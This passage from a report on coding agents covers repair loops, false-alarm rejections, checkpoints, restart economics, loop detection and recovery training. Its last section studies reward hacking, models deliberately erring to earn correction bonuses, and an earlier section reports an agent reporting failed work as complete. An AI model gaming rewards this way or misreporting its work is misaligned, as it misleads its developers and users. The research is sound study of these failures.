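| Kimi K3, same conversation | 31% | 47% | 48% after three rounds |
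| Claude Opus 5.5, fresh conversation | 17% | 45% | 29% after four rounds |
| GPT-6.1, fresh conversation | 13% | 37% | 14% after four rounds |

In the same conversation, naming the tests once repaired about as many misses as three bare rejections. In a fresh conversation, even four bare rejections repaired fewer than naming the tests once. Further rejections helped little. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, no round after the fourth repaired more than about 2% of the misses, and over 40% remained after eight rounds.

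A test's name can reveal part of the requirement. For example, the names of the two tests that GPT-5.6 broke in Cleo point to the argument and option decorators. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) says that test output in a repair loop can help diagnose a fault as well as show whether the code passes, and recommends that researchers report how much of it the agent sees. The extra information helps a user who wants working code, but each repair still needs to be checked. In the fresh conversations, about 12% of the repair rounds with named tests broke something that had passed, compared with 5% to 7% of those with a bare message.

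### The cost of a false alarm

A user may also reject correct work by mistake. To measure the damage, Cuadron and Gupta sent the failure message at random after some correct submissions by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents almost always changed something in response. In the same conversation, these unnecessary repair rounds broke the work less than 2% of the time, compared with damage rates of 6% to 44% for the small models that worked blind on C++ programs.

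Occasional false alarms therefore do little harm. On a set of 100 chains, GPT-5.6 completed 44 with no verdicts and 60 with accurate ones. When one in ten correct submissions was wrongly rejected, it completed 58. When half were, it completed 47, losing most of the benefit.

False alarms did more damage in a fresh conversation, where the agent had to work out what it had done before and then look for a fault that didn't exist. Between 3.5% and 11.4% of those repair rounds broke a passing test. GPT-5.6 broke a test in 7% of them, compared with 1.4% when it stayed in the same conversation.

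At those rates, rejecting everything as a precaution can backfire. When a request doesn't build on earlier failures, about 36 of every 1,000 submissions by Opus 5.5 are wrong. If a user rejected all 1,000 with a bare message in a fresh conversation, the agent would repair about six of the wrong ones. It would also break about 43 of the correct ones, even at the lower of its two measured damage rates, 4.5%. These totals are approximate because the rates come from separate experiments, but the difference is large. The user needs some evidence of a fault before asking for a repair.

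### How far these results apply

BOBA-Bench uses only Python, and half of its projects had 424 lines of code or fewer when their first chain began. Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested nine models on 69 chains in nine languages. Each chain had 5 to 15 steps, and each step represented several hours of engineering. The best model solved 18.5% of the chains, and 38 chains were not solved by any model. Long chains are difficult outside Python too, but a solve rate doesn't show how much a check after each step would help.

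Some of the failures in BOBA-Bench are not the agent's fault. Models wrote and approved the descriptions, and people have not yet reviewed them. When another model re-examined the most suspicious failures, it attributed 795 of the 4,787 total failures (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. Another model or another attempt passed 96% of the requests that an agent failed, so most of the requests were at least possible.

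The hidden tests also don't measure readability or whether the user would be satisfied, and they miss damage to any behaviour they don't cover, so the real number of regressions is probably higher than the number measured. A verdict may help less in ordinary use than in the experiment, where it came from tests that most users don't have.

### What to check and what to tell the agent

The results support a simple routine for a series of requests on the same code.

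1. Before the agent starts, write down a few examples of what the change should do, including an unusual input. If a model writes the tests, give it the request in a separate conversation, before any code exists. Read the tests and remove anything the request doesn't require.
2. When the agent says it has finished, run the new tests, the project's existing tests and the tests from every earlier request. Then use the feature once by hand, with an input that differs from the ones in the tests.
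3. If a test fails, find out whether it still describes what you want. If a later request changed that behaviour on purpose, update the test so that the agent doesn't restore the old version.
4. If the fault is real, report it in the conversation where the agent made the change. Name the failing test, or give the input, the result you expected and the result you got. If you only know that something is wrong, say that much.
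5. After the repair, run all the tests again, including those that passed before.
6. Start the next request only when the tests pass. If you have found no fault, don't ask for another repair as a precaution.

Checking after every request is best. If each request has a 5% chance of failing, a user who checks only after every fifth request will find at least one failure in about 23% of the checks, and the agent may have built up to four more requests on it. If checking every request is too much work, the most important changes to check are those that the next request depends on.

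Once the tests exist, running them takes little time or money. In BOBA-Bench, a typical check took about 17 seconds and cost roughly a tenth of a cent in computing time, while the model calls for a whole chain averaged $9 to $22. Most of the expense is in writing good tests and keeping them up to date.

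## Deciding whether to wait, roll back or start again

A failed check shows the user that something is wrong, and the user then has to choose what to do about it.

| Response | What it keeps | What it loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | The files and the conversation | The error stays until the agent finds it |
| Give the agent a correction | The files and the conversation | A wrong correction can send the agent after the wrong fault |
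| Return the files to a checkpoint | The conversation | Every edit since the checkpoint, good or bad |
| Clear the conversation | The files | What the agent learned about the project, along with its wrong guesses |
| Restore the files and clear the conversation | The checkpoint and the original request | All the work and knowledge since the checkpoint |

### What a checkpoint restores

Coding agents differ in what they can restore. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes Cline, which by default saves the project's files after each file change and terminal command. The user can then restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes restores the files but adjusts only the most recent turn of the conversation.

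An agent may also install packages, start services or fill a database. *Returning to Development States* (2026) points out that a checkpoint of the source code misses these changes, while a snapshot of the whole machine keeps them. Suppose an agent renames a database column and the user then restores only the code. The old code will look for a column that no longer exists, and the agent may mistake the resulting error for a new bug.

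Simple checkpoints take little time or storage. *RippleCP* (2026) saved the project files and the agent's transcript in an average of 4.4 seconds and restored them in 9.7 seconds. The compressed checkpoints averaged 14 megabytes, although they left out running processes. A harness could therefore save one every time the tests pass. Kim and colleagues found five correct patches that agents later spoiled, and such checkpoints might have preserved them.

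Sometimes it is better to roll back to an earlier checkpoint than to the latest one. *HerAgent* (2026), a harness for setting up software environments, divides the work into blocks and saves a checkpoint after each block that passes its checks. If a block fails, the agent first tries to repair it. If the evidence suggests an earlier block caused the failure, the harness returns to the checkpoint before that earlier block, which keeps the sound work up to that point and discards everything after it.

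### How often agents recover unaided

An agent may fix an error before anyone needs to step in. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 trajectories from desktop and web tasks. Agents recovered on their own from 54.8% of the errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively.

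Different models attempted the two sets of tasks, so the gap in results may not come from the tasks. The choice of model clearly matters, since on desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 64.4% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8%.

Recovering from only some of the errors didn't seem to help. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. One remaining error can be enough to ruin a task. Partial recovery also requires at least two errors by definition, so those runs may involve harder tasks.

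After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But some types of error are easier to fix than others, so this pattern could appear even if the agents learned nothing.

Duan and colleagues also built ReCoF, a predictor for deciding when a user should intervene. It receives the task and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. Classifiers trained on earlier errors use the text and screenshots to estimate whether the agent will recover. A language model makes a separate prediction from the same material. A final formula then weights the classifiers' estimates based on that prediction and on which model runs the agent. The user should wait if the result favours recovery and intervene otherwise.

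Depending on the agent's model, ReCoF identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent would not fix. When it predicted that an agent would not recover, it was right about 70% of the time, so roughly three in ten interventions would interrupt an agent that was going to recover. Duan and colleagues didn't test any interventions, so the results don't show whether intervening would help. ReCoF also needs something else to detect the error first.

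Recovery is common in command-line work too. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs on Terminal-Bench included at least one error that the agent fixed. The median successful recovery took five steps, while failed attempts took 12. They recommend capping recovery effort, but a strict limit of five steps could cut off many recoveries that would have worked.

The agent's response to evidence may be a better guide for deciding whether to wait than the number of steps. In 92% of successful runs, the agent acted on at least one sign of error while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Waiting therefore makes more sense when the agent changes its approach in response to new results than when it ignores them.

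Agents can also stop too early. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), agents faced a temporary failure of their tools. In ten of 816 runs, they gave up, asked for help and returned an empty patch. All ten runs came from two models, and in each the editor was the first tool to fail. The editor also failed first in 14 other runs by those models, but the agents continued and produced a patch every time, mostly by switching to the command line.

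### What a correction needs to contain

If the agent doesn't recover, the user can tell it about the error. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how much detail the user needs to give. It collected 129 errors agents made in simulated customer service and other tasks involving software tools. In one, an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line and got a message that the change had succeeded.

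The researchers restored the state just after each error and had 12 models continue from it. The models got either no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan. A recovery counted as complete only if the agent corrected the error, finished the task and caused no other damage. In tasks with a simulated user, the agent also had to tell the user about the error.

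| Help given | Errors corrected, all models | Recoveries completed, all models | Errors corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Recoveries completed, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location of the error | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Only the plan made much difference for most models. The rates are low partly because 15 of the errors were impossible to fix, another 57 had no known fix, and most of the models were fairly small. Coding agents often do better with a bare notice, as BOBA-Bench showed, probably because they can run the code to look for the fault.

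General advice can make a capable coding agent worse. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu et al., 2026) tested a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 monitors a coding session and sends corrective guidance. On SWE-bench Verified tasks, this method raised the success rate of the small Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%.

A successful correction doesn't always last. In one of the three sets of tasks that Dokme and colleagues used, the agent later undid the correction in 13 of the 84 runs that had corrected the error with a plan. Even when the harness made the correction, the agent undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs. The user should therefore run the check straight after the repair and again at the end of the session.

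Some errors can't be repaired once they are made. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 trajectories step by step, and in nine of them they could identify the exact moment when a fix became impossible. In all nine, that moment was the wrong action itself. Restoring a project's files can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so actions like these have to be checked before the agent takes them.

### Removing one wrong assumption

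When the error is a misunderstanding, it may be possible to remove that part of the conversation and keep the rest. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* presents Loci, a method for doing this. An assistant records a requirement after each exchange with the user and eventually makes a proposal. If the user rejects the proposal, at least one requirement may be wrong, but the rejection doesn't show which.

Suppose an assistant has recorded that the user wants a flight that leaves in the morning, is direct and costs less than $200. The user rejects the flight it suggests. Of the ten other flights that break exactly one of these requirements, seven leave later in the day, two have a stop and one costs more. If only one requirement is wrong and the user is equally likely to want any of the ten flights, there is a 70% chance that the morning requirement is the wrong one. Loci also includes flights that break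 several requirements, but usually gives them less weight because the user would want one only if the assistant had misunderstood several things.

Loci then looks at the most doubtful requirement. It keeps the requirement if the chance of error is low, asks the user to confirm it if the chance is moderate, and removes it without asking if the chance is high.

The researchers tested Loci in a guessing game in which Llama 3.1 8B asked questions to identify a hidden object. After a wrong guess, reaching the right answer took an average of 8.1 more exchanges with Loci, compared with 41.8 when the conversation was restarted. In another comparison, which checked every suspected error with the user, using Loci took 41% fewer exchanges than relying on Llama to locate its own mistakes.

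The advantage was much smaller in dialogues about requests such as finding a cheap hotel, where Loci needed 2.6 exchanges and a restart needed 3.2. In those dialogues, removing doubtful requirements without asking was even quicker, because the assistant could easily ask for the lost details again. The value of a selective repair therefore depends on how much work it takes to recover what a restart would discard.

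Loci needs a complete list of the things a user might want, which a coding request rarely provides. It also assumes that the user's wishes don't change. A user can still use the basic idea by asking the agent to list its assumptions, then checking the one that would best explain the failure.

### Restarts with and without the old edits

A restart discards useful work along with mistakes, so it can do more harm than good. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with 147,002 recorded coding runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same task. They simulated a restart by cutting off an attempt after 20,000 tokens and replacing it with another recorded attempt at the same task. The two attempts together could use at most 75,000 tokens.

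A simple predictor chose the less promising half of the runs to restart. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Harness and model | Continue | Restart the less promising half |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% |

Restarting also used slightly more tokens on average. The new attempt had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the project again. After 20,000 tokens, the predictors were no better than chance at distinguishing a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Their predictions partly separated hard tasks from easy ones, but a restart doesn't make a task easier.

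These results are a strong argument against restarting early because a run looks unpromising. They are less relevant to restarting after several failed repairs, because in the largest set of runs only about a third of the agents had made a detectable edit by the 20,000-token mark.

Wang and colleagues got better results from a restart that kept the earlier edits available. A small model monitored each session and stopped it if failure seemed likely. The harness then started a new conversation with the original files and a full new budget. The prompt described the earlier edits as unverified, and the agent could inspect, apply or ignore them.

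The test used five runs of Qwen3.6-27B on each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The paper's percentages imply that the monitor, at its most sensitive setting, stopped 194 of the 500 runs. Of those, 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

| Response to the alarm | Failures rescued (of 114) | Successes lost (of 80) | Overall success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 66.6% | 0% |
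| Restart from scratch | 23 | 22 | 66.8% | 18% |
| Restart with the old edits available | 33 | 7 | 71.8% | 44% |

Restarting from scratch turned almost exactly as many failures into successes as successes into failures. Most of the benefit of keeping the edits came from false alarms, where the agent could recover work that had been going well. When the harness stopped the session immediately instead of letting the current edits settle, the share of successes lost rose from 8.8% to 18.8%.

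Wang and colleagues carried the edits over to the new attempt instead of a written summary because they found that summaries tied it to the old reasoning. The gain over restarting from scratch is 25 runs on only 100 tasks, so its size is uncertain.

Leaving the old edits in place without a warning can have the opposite effect. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a coding request and the files left by another agent that had already attempted it. The earlier agent had reported the work as complete, but its code failed at least one hidden test. The new agents saw neither the old conversation nor any sign of the failure.

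On tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, GPT-6-Sol solved 65.6% when it started from the original files and 33.5% when it started from the inherited ones. Gemini-3.8-Flash's solve rate fell from 72.2% to 20.0%. Yet the median inherited version already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Depending on the model, 59% to 88% of the failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start.

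Every agent inspected the inherited changes, but none discarded them and started over. In one run, Gemini read the changes, ran the visible tests and submitted the work without editing a file. Gemini had passed all 11 of the failing hidden tests when it started from the original files.

The two experiments used different tasks and models, so the warning may not explain the whole contrast. The inherited work also came from another model, and Li and colleagues chose only failed attempts. Still, a user who clears the conversation should either restore the files or tell the new agent which tests the existing work fails.

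### When a restart becomes cheaper

Whether to try another repair or restart depends on how much each costs and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a reliable test shows when the code is correct. The first attempt in a fresh session costs $4, because the agent has to read the project, and succeeds 40% of the time. Each repair costs $1. The first repair succeeds 30% of the time, and the chance halves with each further repair, to 15%, 7.5% and 3.75%.

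If the user always restarts after a set number of failed repairs, the average cost of a success is the expected cost of one session divided by its chance of success. With one repair, for example, a session costs $4, plus another $1 60% of the time, for an average of $4.60. It succeeds with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 58%, so a success costs an average of $4.60/0.58, or $7.93.

| Repairs before a restart | Chance the session succeeds | Expected cost of the session | Average cost of a success |
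|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | 58% | $4.60 | $7.93 |
| 2 | 64% | $5.02 | $7.81 |
| 3 | 67% | $5.38 | $8.03 |
| 4 | 68% | $5.71 | $8.37 |

The cheapest policy is to restart after two failed repairs. A user who never restarted would eventually get stuck in about 31% of sessions, because the later repairs have almost no chance of working. The general rule is:

```
repair again if   cost of the repair / its chance of success
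                  is less than the average cost of a success after a restart
```

The second repair costs $6.67 per success ($1/0.15), less than the $7.81 for a restart. The third costs $13.33 ($1/0.075), so a restart is cheaper. If the first attempt in a fresh session cost $12 instead of $4, a success after a restart would cost about $20, and a third repair would be worth trying, but not a fourth. Tripling the cost of a fresh attempt justifies only one more repair because the chance of success falls so quickly.

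The speed of that fall varies between models. Adnan and Kuhn model it as E(t) = E₀e^(−λt), where E(t) is the effectiveness of attempt t and λ is the rate of decline. They estimate λ at 0.46 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 1.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, so effectiveness falls with each attempt by 37% for Qwen and 67% for Llama. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the user should still restart after two repairs at the Qwen rate, but after only one at the Llama rate. Both estimates come from older models on short Python problems, so they are not a guide to current agents.

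The weakest assumption is that a restart has the original chance of success. Suppose the 40% average comes from an agent that solves half of its tasks 80% of the time and the other half never. After one failed attempt, there is only a one-in-six chance that the task is one the agent can solve, so a fresh attempt succeeds about 13% of the time. Similarly, in the runs that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, repeated attempts at the same task usually had the same outcome. A realistic calculation would therefore use the success rate of second sessions on tasks where the first session failed.

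### Signs that a session should stop

A harness can detect the simplest loops automatically. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same result, and it reports that loops persist even when the agent has a summary designed to preserve its past actions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that compares tool calls and catches identical ones within three repetitions. Its developers added this check after seeing agents repeatedly try to read a file that didn't exist. A limit on total steps was too coarse to catch the problem.

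*TIDE* (2026) measures looping with a loop ratio, the share of an agent's actions that repeat a cycle it has just completed. If an agent opens and closes a file three times in a row during a 20-step run, the second and third cycles contain four repeated actions, so the ratio is 20%.

These methods can miss an agent that makes an edit, reverses it with a different command and then makes it again. Comparing the files themselves after each edit would reveal that an old version has returned. The most useful signs for a user to watch for are:

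| Sign | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The same command keeps giving the same result | The agent is stuck in a loop | Interrupt it and supply the missing information or another tool |
| An edit undoes an earlier one | The agent is switching between two versions without new evidence | Test both versions and keep the better one |
| The same failure returns after two different fixes | The diagnosis is probably wrong | Start a fresh conversation with the failing test but without the old diagnosis |
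| Old tests begin to fail | The latest change broke something | Return to the last checkpoint where they passed, unless the fix is obvious |
| The agent ignores an error or a stated requirement | Its account of the task is unreliable | Point to the evidence once, then restart if it ignores that too |

When these signs appear early, acting on them can save a lot of work. Runs in which the agent kept repeating the same approach made up 15% of the failed Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, but accounted for 29% of the wasted steps. But no experiment has tested this set of signs as a rule for stopping, and one sign on its own may be a false alarm. Saving the current files first makes an unnecessary restart easy to undo.

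## Training agents to recover from their own mistakes

A harness can restore files and restart conversations, but developers can also train the model itself to recover. Developers often train coding agents by imitation: a stronger model solves a set of tasks, and a weaker one learns to predict its actions. But the stronger model rarely makes the mistakes that the weaker one will make, so its solutions contain few examples of how to recover from them.

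### Why good demonstrations are not enough

Suppose an agent is trained only on demonstrations in which an expert opens the right file, but at step 4 of a task it opens the wrong one. Its conversation history is now unlike anything in its training, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on the resulting damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner's error rate is ε in situations the expert would reach. The learner's expected total penalty is then at most T²ε more than the expert's, because the learner can be expected to make about Tε mistakes and each can spoil up to T steps. For some tasks, the penalty does grow with the square of the number of steps.

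Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner trains on the expert's demonstrations and then attempts the tasks itself. The expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the old and new examples together. After several rounds, the examples cover the situations that follow the learner's own mistakes.

With DAgger, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε plus a constant. T is the number of steps, ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

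The table compares the two cases for an error rate of 0.1%. The third column assumes that the first error spoils that step and every later one, as in the p^t model. The last column assumes that no error spoils more than five steps, and leaves out the constant.

| Steps | Imitation limit (T²ε) | Steps lost if the first error is permanent | Limit with recovery (uTε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
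| 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 160 | 70.5 | 2.0 |

Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the loss without recovery but only doubles it with recovery.

The improvement depends on u staying small. If a wrong action deletes the only copy of a file, the expert can't recover either, so u can be as large as T and the limit grows with the square of T again. The table also uses the same error rate throughout, although a learner may find the situations after a mistake harder to master. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss function, which large neural networks don't have. For language models, the theory explains why DAgger should help but doesn't predict how much.

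### Expert takeovers in coding sessions

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, looked for this drift in coding agents. They converted the histories of student and expert runs on ten tasks into lists of numbers and measured the distance between the two groups at each step. The distance rose sharply between about steps 10 and 30 and kept growing afterwards, even though the students had already trained on the expert's runs.

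They then collected runs in which the student started a task and the expert took over at a random point in the first 30 steps. In one run, the student spent 29 steps failing to find a bug, which the expert then found and fixed. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 ordinary demonstrations solved 36.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The same model trained on 2,000 demonstrations and 961 takeovers solved 40.0%, or 20 more of the 500 tasks.

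*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original DAgger algorithm. At each step, either the student or the teacher was randomly chosen to act, and the teacher was chosen less often as training went on. The teacher also supplied the action it would have taken at every step, including those where the student acted.

| Training method | 4B model | 8B model |
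|---|---|---|
| Imitation of complete teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| One takeover per run | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed step by step | 27.3% | 29.8% |

These figures are shares of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, so they don't show whether the agents recovered from mistakes more often or made fewer of them. Both methods also need a stronger model to supply the corrections, so they are of little use to a developer whose model is already the best available.

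### Why finished corrections did not work

A model can also learn from its own attempts. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on its own successful corrections in competition mathematics. The model answered each problem and revised its answer without feedback, and the researchers trained it on the revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one. After this training, revising still lowered its accuracy, from 55.4% to 41.2%. The training examples had included no right answers for the model to leave unchanged, but when the researchers added some, revising raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

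They identified two causes. First, the training examples contained the old model's mistakes, and as training went on, the model got better at correcting those but worse at correcting its own. Second, the model could score well in training by giving its best answer first and then changing little or nothing.

The SCoRe method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes new attempts throughout training and the successful ones become more likely. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second attempt while keeping its first close to the original model's. In the second stage, it trains on both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

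On HumanEval, SCoRe raised the repair rate of Gemini 1.0 Pro from about 17% to 32% and cut its damage rate from about 9% to 6%. In the two-state model, these changes would raise the long-run share of correct programs from 65% to 85%. Gemini 1.0 Pro is an old model, and in this test it revised each program only once and couldn't run its code.

### Turning failed patches into training

Liufu and colleagues adapted this idea to coding agents that can see test results. Their method, FC-SWE, trains Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 4,518 tasks from projects that don't appear in SWE-bench Verified.

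In each training step, the model makes eight separate attempts at each of 16 tasks. If a patch fails its tests, the harness restores the original files and starts one more attempt. The model is given the original issue, the failed patch and the test output, and it may keep, revise or discard that patch.

Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its own patch passes and 0 if it fails, whatever happens in the other attempt. The method compares each reward with the average of all the other attempts at the same task. Suppose three of the eight first attempts and two of the five retries pass, making five successes in 13 attempts. For a successful attempt, four of the other 12 succeeded, so its reward is 0.67 above their average (1 − 4/12). For a failed attempt, five of the other 12 succeeded, so its reward is 0.42 below their average. Training scales these differences and uses them to make the actions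 in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

The main baseline, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), starts from the same model and uses the same kind of comparison, but includes only the eight first attempts. Another version allows retries but hides the failed patch and test output during training. This shows how much of any gain comes from the extra attempts alone.

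In the final test, every model could see the failure record on its second attempt. The table averages three runs through SWE-bench Verified.

| Training | Solved on first attempt | Solved within two attempts | Failures repaired on second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 27.9% | 36.3% | 11.6% |
| GRPO, first attempts only | 38.9% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Retries without the failure record | 40.4% | 47.9% | 12.6% |
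| FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% | 19.0% |

Giving agents extra attempts without the record of what went wrong slightly improved their first patches but lowered their repair rate below GRPO's. That record therefore seems to matter for learning to recover.

### Better first patches and better repairs

More than half of FC-SWE's advantage over GRPO comes from better first patches. Across the three runs, FC-SWE solved 792 of 1,500 tasks within two attempts, and GRPO solved 727. If FC-SWE had repaired its failures only as often as GRPO did, it would have solved about 763. Better first patches therefore account for about 36 of the 65 extra tasks, and better repairs for about 29.

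The gain in repairs is uncertain. A gap as large as that between 15.7% and 19.0% would appear by chance about 7% of the time even if all the runs were independent, which they weren't, because they repeated the same 500 tasks. Liufu and colleagues trained each method only once, and they chose which version of FC-SWE to report partly by its score on 100 of the test tasks. In a single run through the benchmark, a version saved later in training did slightly better on first attempts but repaired only 15.7% of its failures, compared with 20.4% for the chosen version.

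Restarting also provides much of the benefit. When the GRPO model tried again with no record of its failure, it solved 18.6% of the tasks it had first failed, almost as many as FC-SWE did with the record. That would bring its two-attempt total to about 50%, compared with 52.8% for FC-SWE. Only the FC-SWE model did better with the failure record than without it. Users of a model without this training may therefore get better results by hiding a failed patch from the model than by showing it.

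FC-SWE still outperformed GRPO when the models got more attempts than they had in training. With up to 11 attempts, FC-SWE solved 70.7% of the tasks, compared with 67.3% for GRPO. To solve 60% of the tasks, FC-SWE used about 5.1 million tokens per task and GRPO used about 6.3 million.

The paper gives no overall regression rate, so we can't tell whether recovery training makes patches less likely to break old behaviour. Its one clear example, django-14493, comes from a first attempt. The model also got feedback from the benchmark's own tests, which ordinary users don't have. The harness restored the files before each retry, so FC-SWE was never trained to repair code it had already damaged, which is the harder problem in a long series of requests.

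### Recovery from a damaged starting point

Researchers who train agents to operate phones and desktop computers have worked on that problem more directly. *GUI-Reflection* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) created artificial mistakes from recordings of successful phone sessions. Sometimes a model changed the stated goal so that a recorded action became wrong. Other times it inserted an action with no effect, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page. The agent then learned to recognise the mistake at the next step and undo it or try something else.

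Real mistakes often take longer to show. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses failures collected from working agents. The method returns to the point of the error in a failed run, gives an agent advice drawn from other attempts, and lets it continue. It also restarts successful runs from points where the agent seems likely to err, which produces new kinds of mistakes to learn from.

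Researchers compared sources of training data by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples each time. Corrections made up a tenth of the examples in the datasets that included them.

| Ordinary steps | Corrections | Success after an error | Success on ordinary desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people | None | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| From people | Of people's mistakes | 11.5% | 16.1% |
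| From people | Of agents' mistakes | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| From agents | Of agents' mistakes | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Corrections of agents' mistakes helped much more than corrections of people's mistakes, even though those agents were not the model being trained. This fits the theory behind DAgger, since the examples from agents were closer to the situations the model would reach.

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) used longer tasks across several applications. In the failures they labelled, errors became visible a median of 17 steps after they happened. For each training example, they replayed a failed run to some point after the error and gave a model a hint about what had gone wrong. If the model then completed the task, they kept its continuation but removed the hint, so that the model being trained had to learn to notice the error without being told.

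This training raised the share of inherited errors that a Qwen model noticed from 19.9% to 35.2%. The same amount of training on successful runs raised it only to 23.6%, so additional training alone doesn't explain most of the gain. But the trained model rarely completed the task. When it took over immediately after the error, at least one of its three tries succeeded in 4.7% of cases, up from 1.2%. When it took over 20 or more steps later, it never succeeded.

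The gain was much larger when the model started tasks from the beginning. Its success rate within three tries rose from 9.2% to 24.5% on the benchmark that supplied the original tasks, and from 24.1% to 34.9% on a separate set of web tasks. As with FC-SWE, training on recovery seems to improve ordinary work, possibly because ordinary runs contain many small errors, which are easier to fix than the ones in the recovery test.

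### Whether the training teaches bad habits

If training rewards correction, a model might learn to make mistakes so that it can fix them. Suppose a model is trained to maximize its total points over two attempts. Each correct attempt earns one point, and a bonus adds twice the improvement from the first attempt to the second. Two correct attempts earn two points, but a wrong attempt followed by a correct one earns three.

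This has happened in practice. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which rewards a model for correcting a flawed first answer, reports the exploit in the project's own code, so its researchers checked that first-answer accuracy didn't fall during training. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) warns of the same danger when the reward is only the difference between two attempts, and instead uses a reward that adds up over the attempts.

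SCoRe gives a bonus for correcting a wrong first attempt, which could encourage a model to make mistakes deliberately. But it calculates the reward for each attempt separately, so a wrong first attempt earns nothing from a later correction. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% in mathematics, while on HumanEval the model solved about two fewer of the 164 problems on its first attempt. Neither result suggests that the model was making mistakes deliberately.

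FC-SWE has the same protection. Liufu and colleagues also tested a version without it, in which a successful retry earned a reward for the failed first attempt too. That version solved 41.4% of tasks on the first attempt and repaired 17.7% of its failures, compared with 43.2% and 20.4% for normal FC-SWE. The lower scores are consistent with the concern, but the comparison used one run of each model and versions from different points in training.

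A model can also learn mistakes by imitating runs that contain them. The usual protection is masking, which leaves the mistakes in the conversation for the model to read but doesn't train it to produce them. When Lauffer and colleagues removed the masking from the student's steps, their larger model solved 31.8% of the tasks instead of 40.0%, barely more than before the training. Masking made no difference to their smaller model. Filtering out runs with repeated actions helped both models, because some runs had looped but eventually passed the tests.

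*SWE-Lego* (2026) masks individual steps that produced an error message, which improved its coding model by more than two percentage points. It makes an exception for errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, since the agent may need to see a failing test. *Let It Flow* (2025) also masks steps in which a tool fails.

Training on corrections can also teach a model to find fault with correct work. In the experiments by Bu and colleagues, performance was best when corrections made up 10% of the training data. At 30%, the model did worse than with no corrections, and even the final version sometimes spent steps on needless reflection. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by training a model to check its answer and continue only if it finds an error.

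SCoRe directly penalises damage to correct work, but FC-SWE doesn't. FC-SWE's runs end as soon as a patch passes, in both training and testing, so its damage rate is unknown. In CUA-Recovery, all the recovery examples contain an error, and so do all the cases that measure whether the agent notices one. An agent that suspected an error in every piece of inherited work would therefore score perfectly on that measure.
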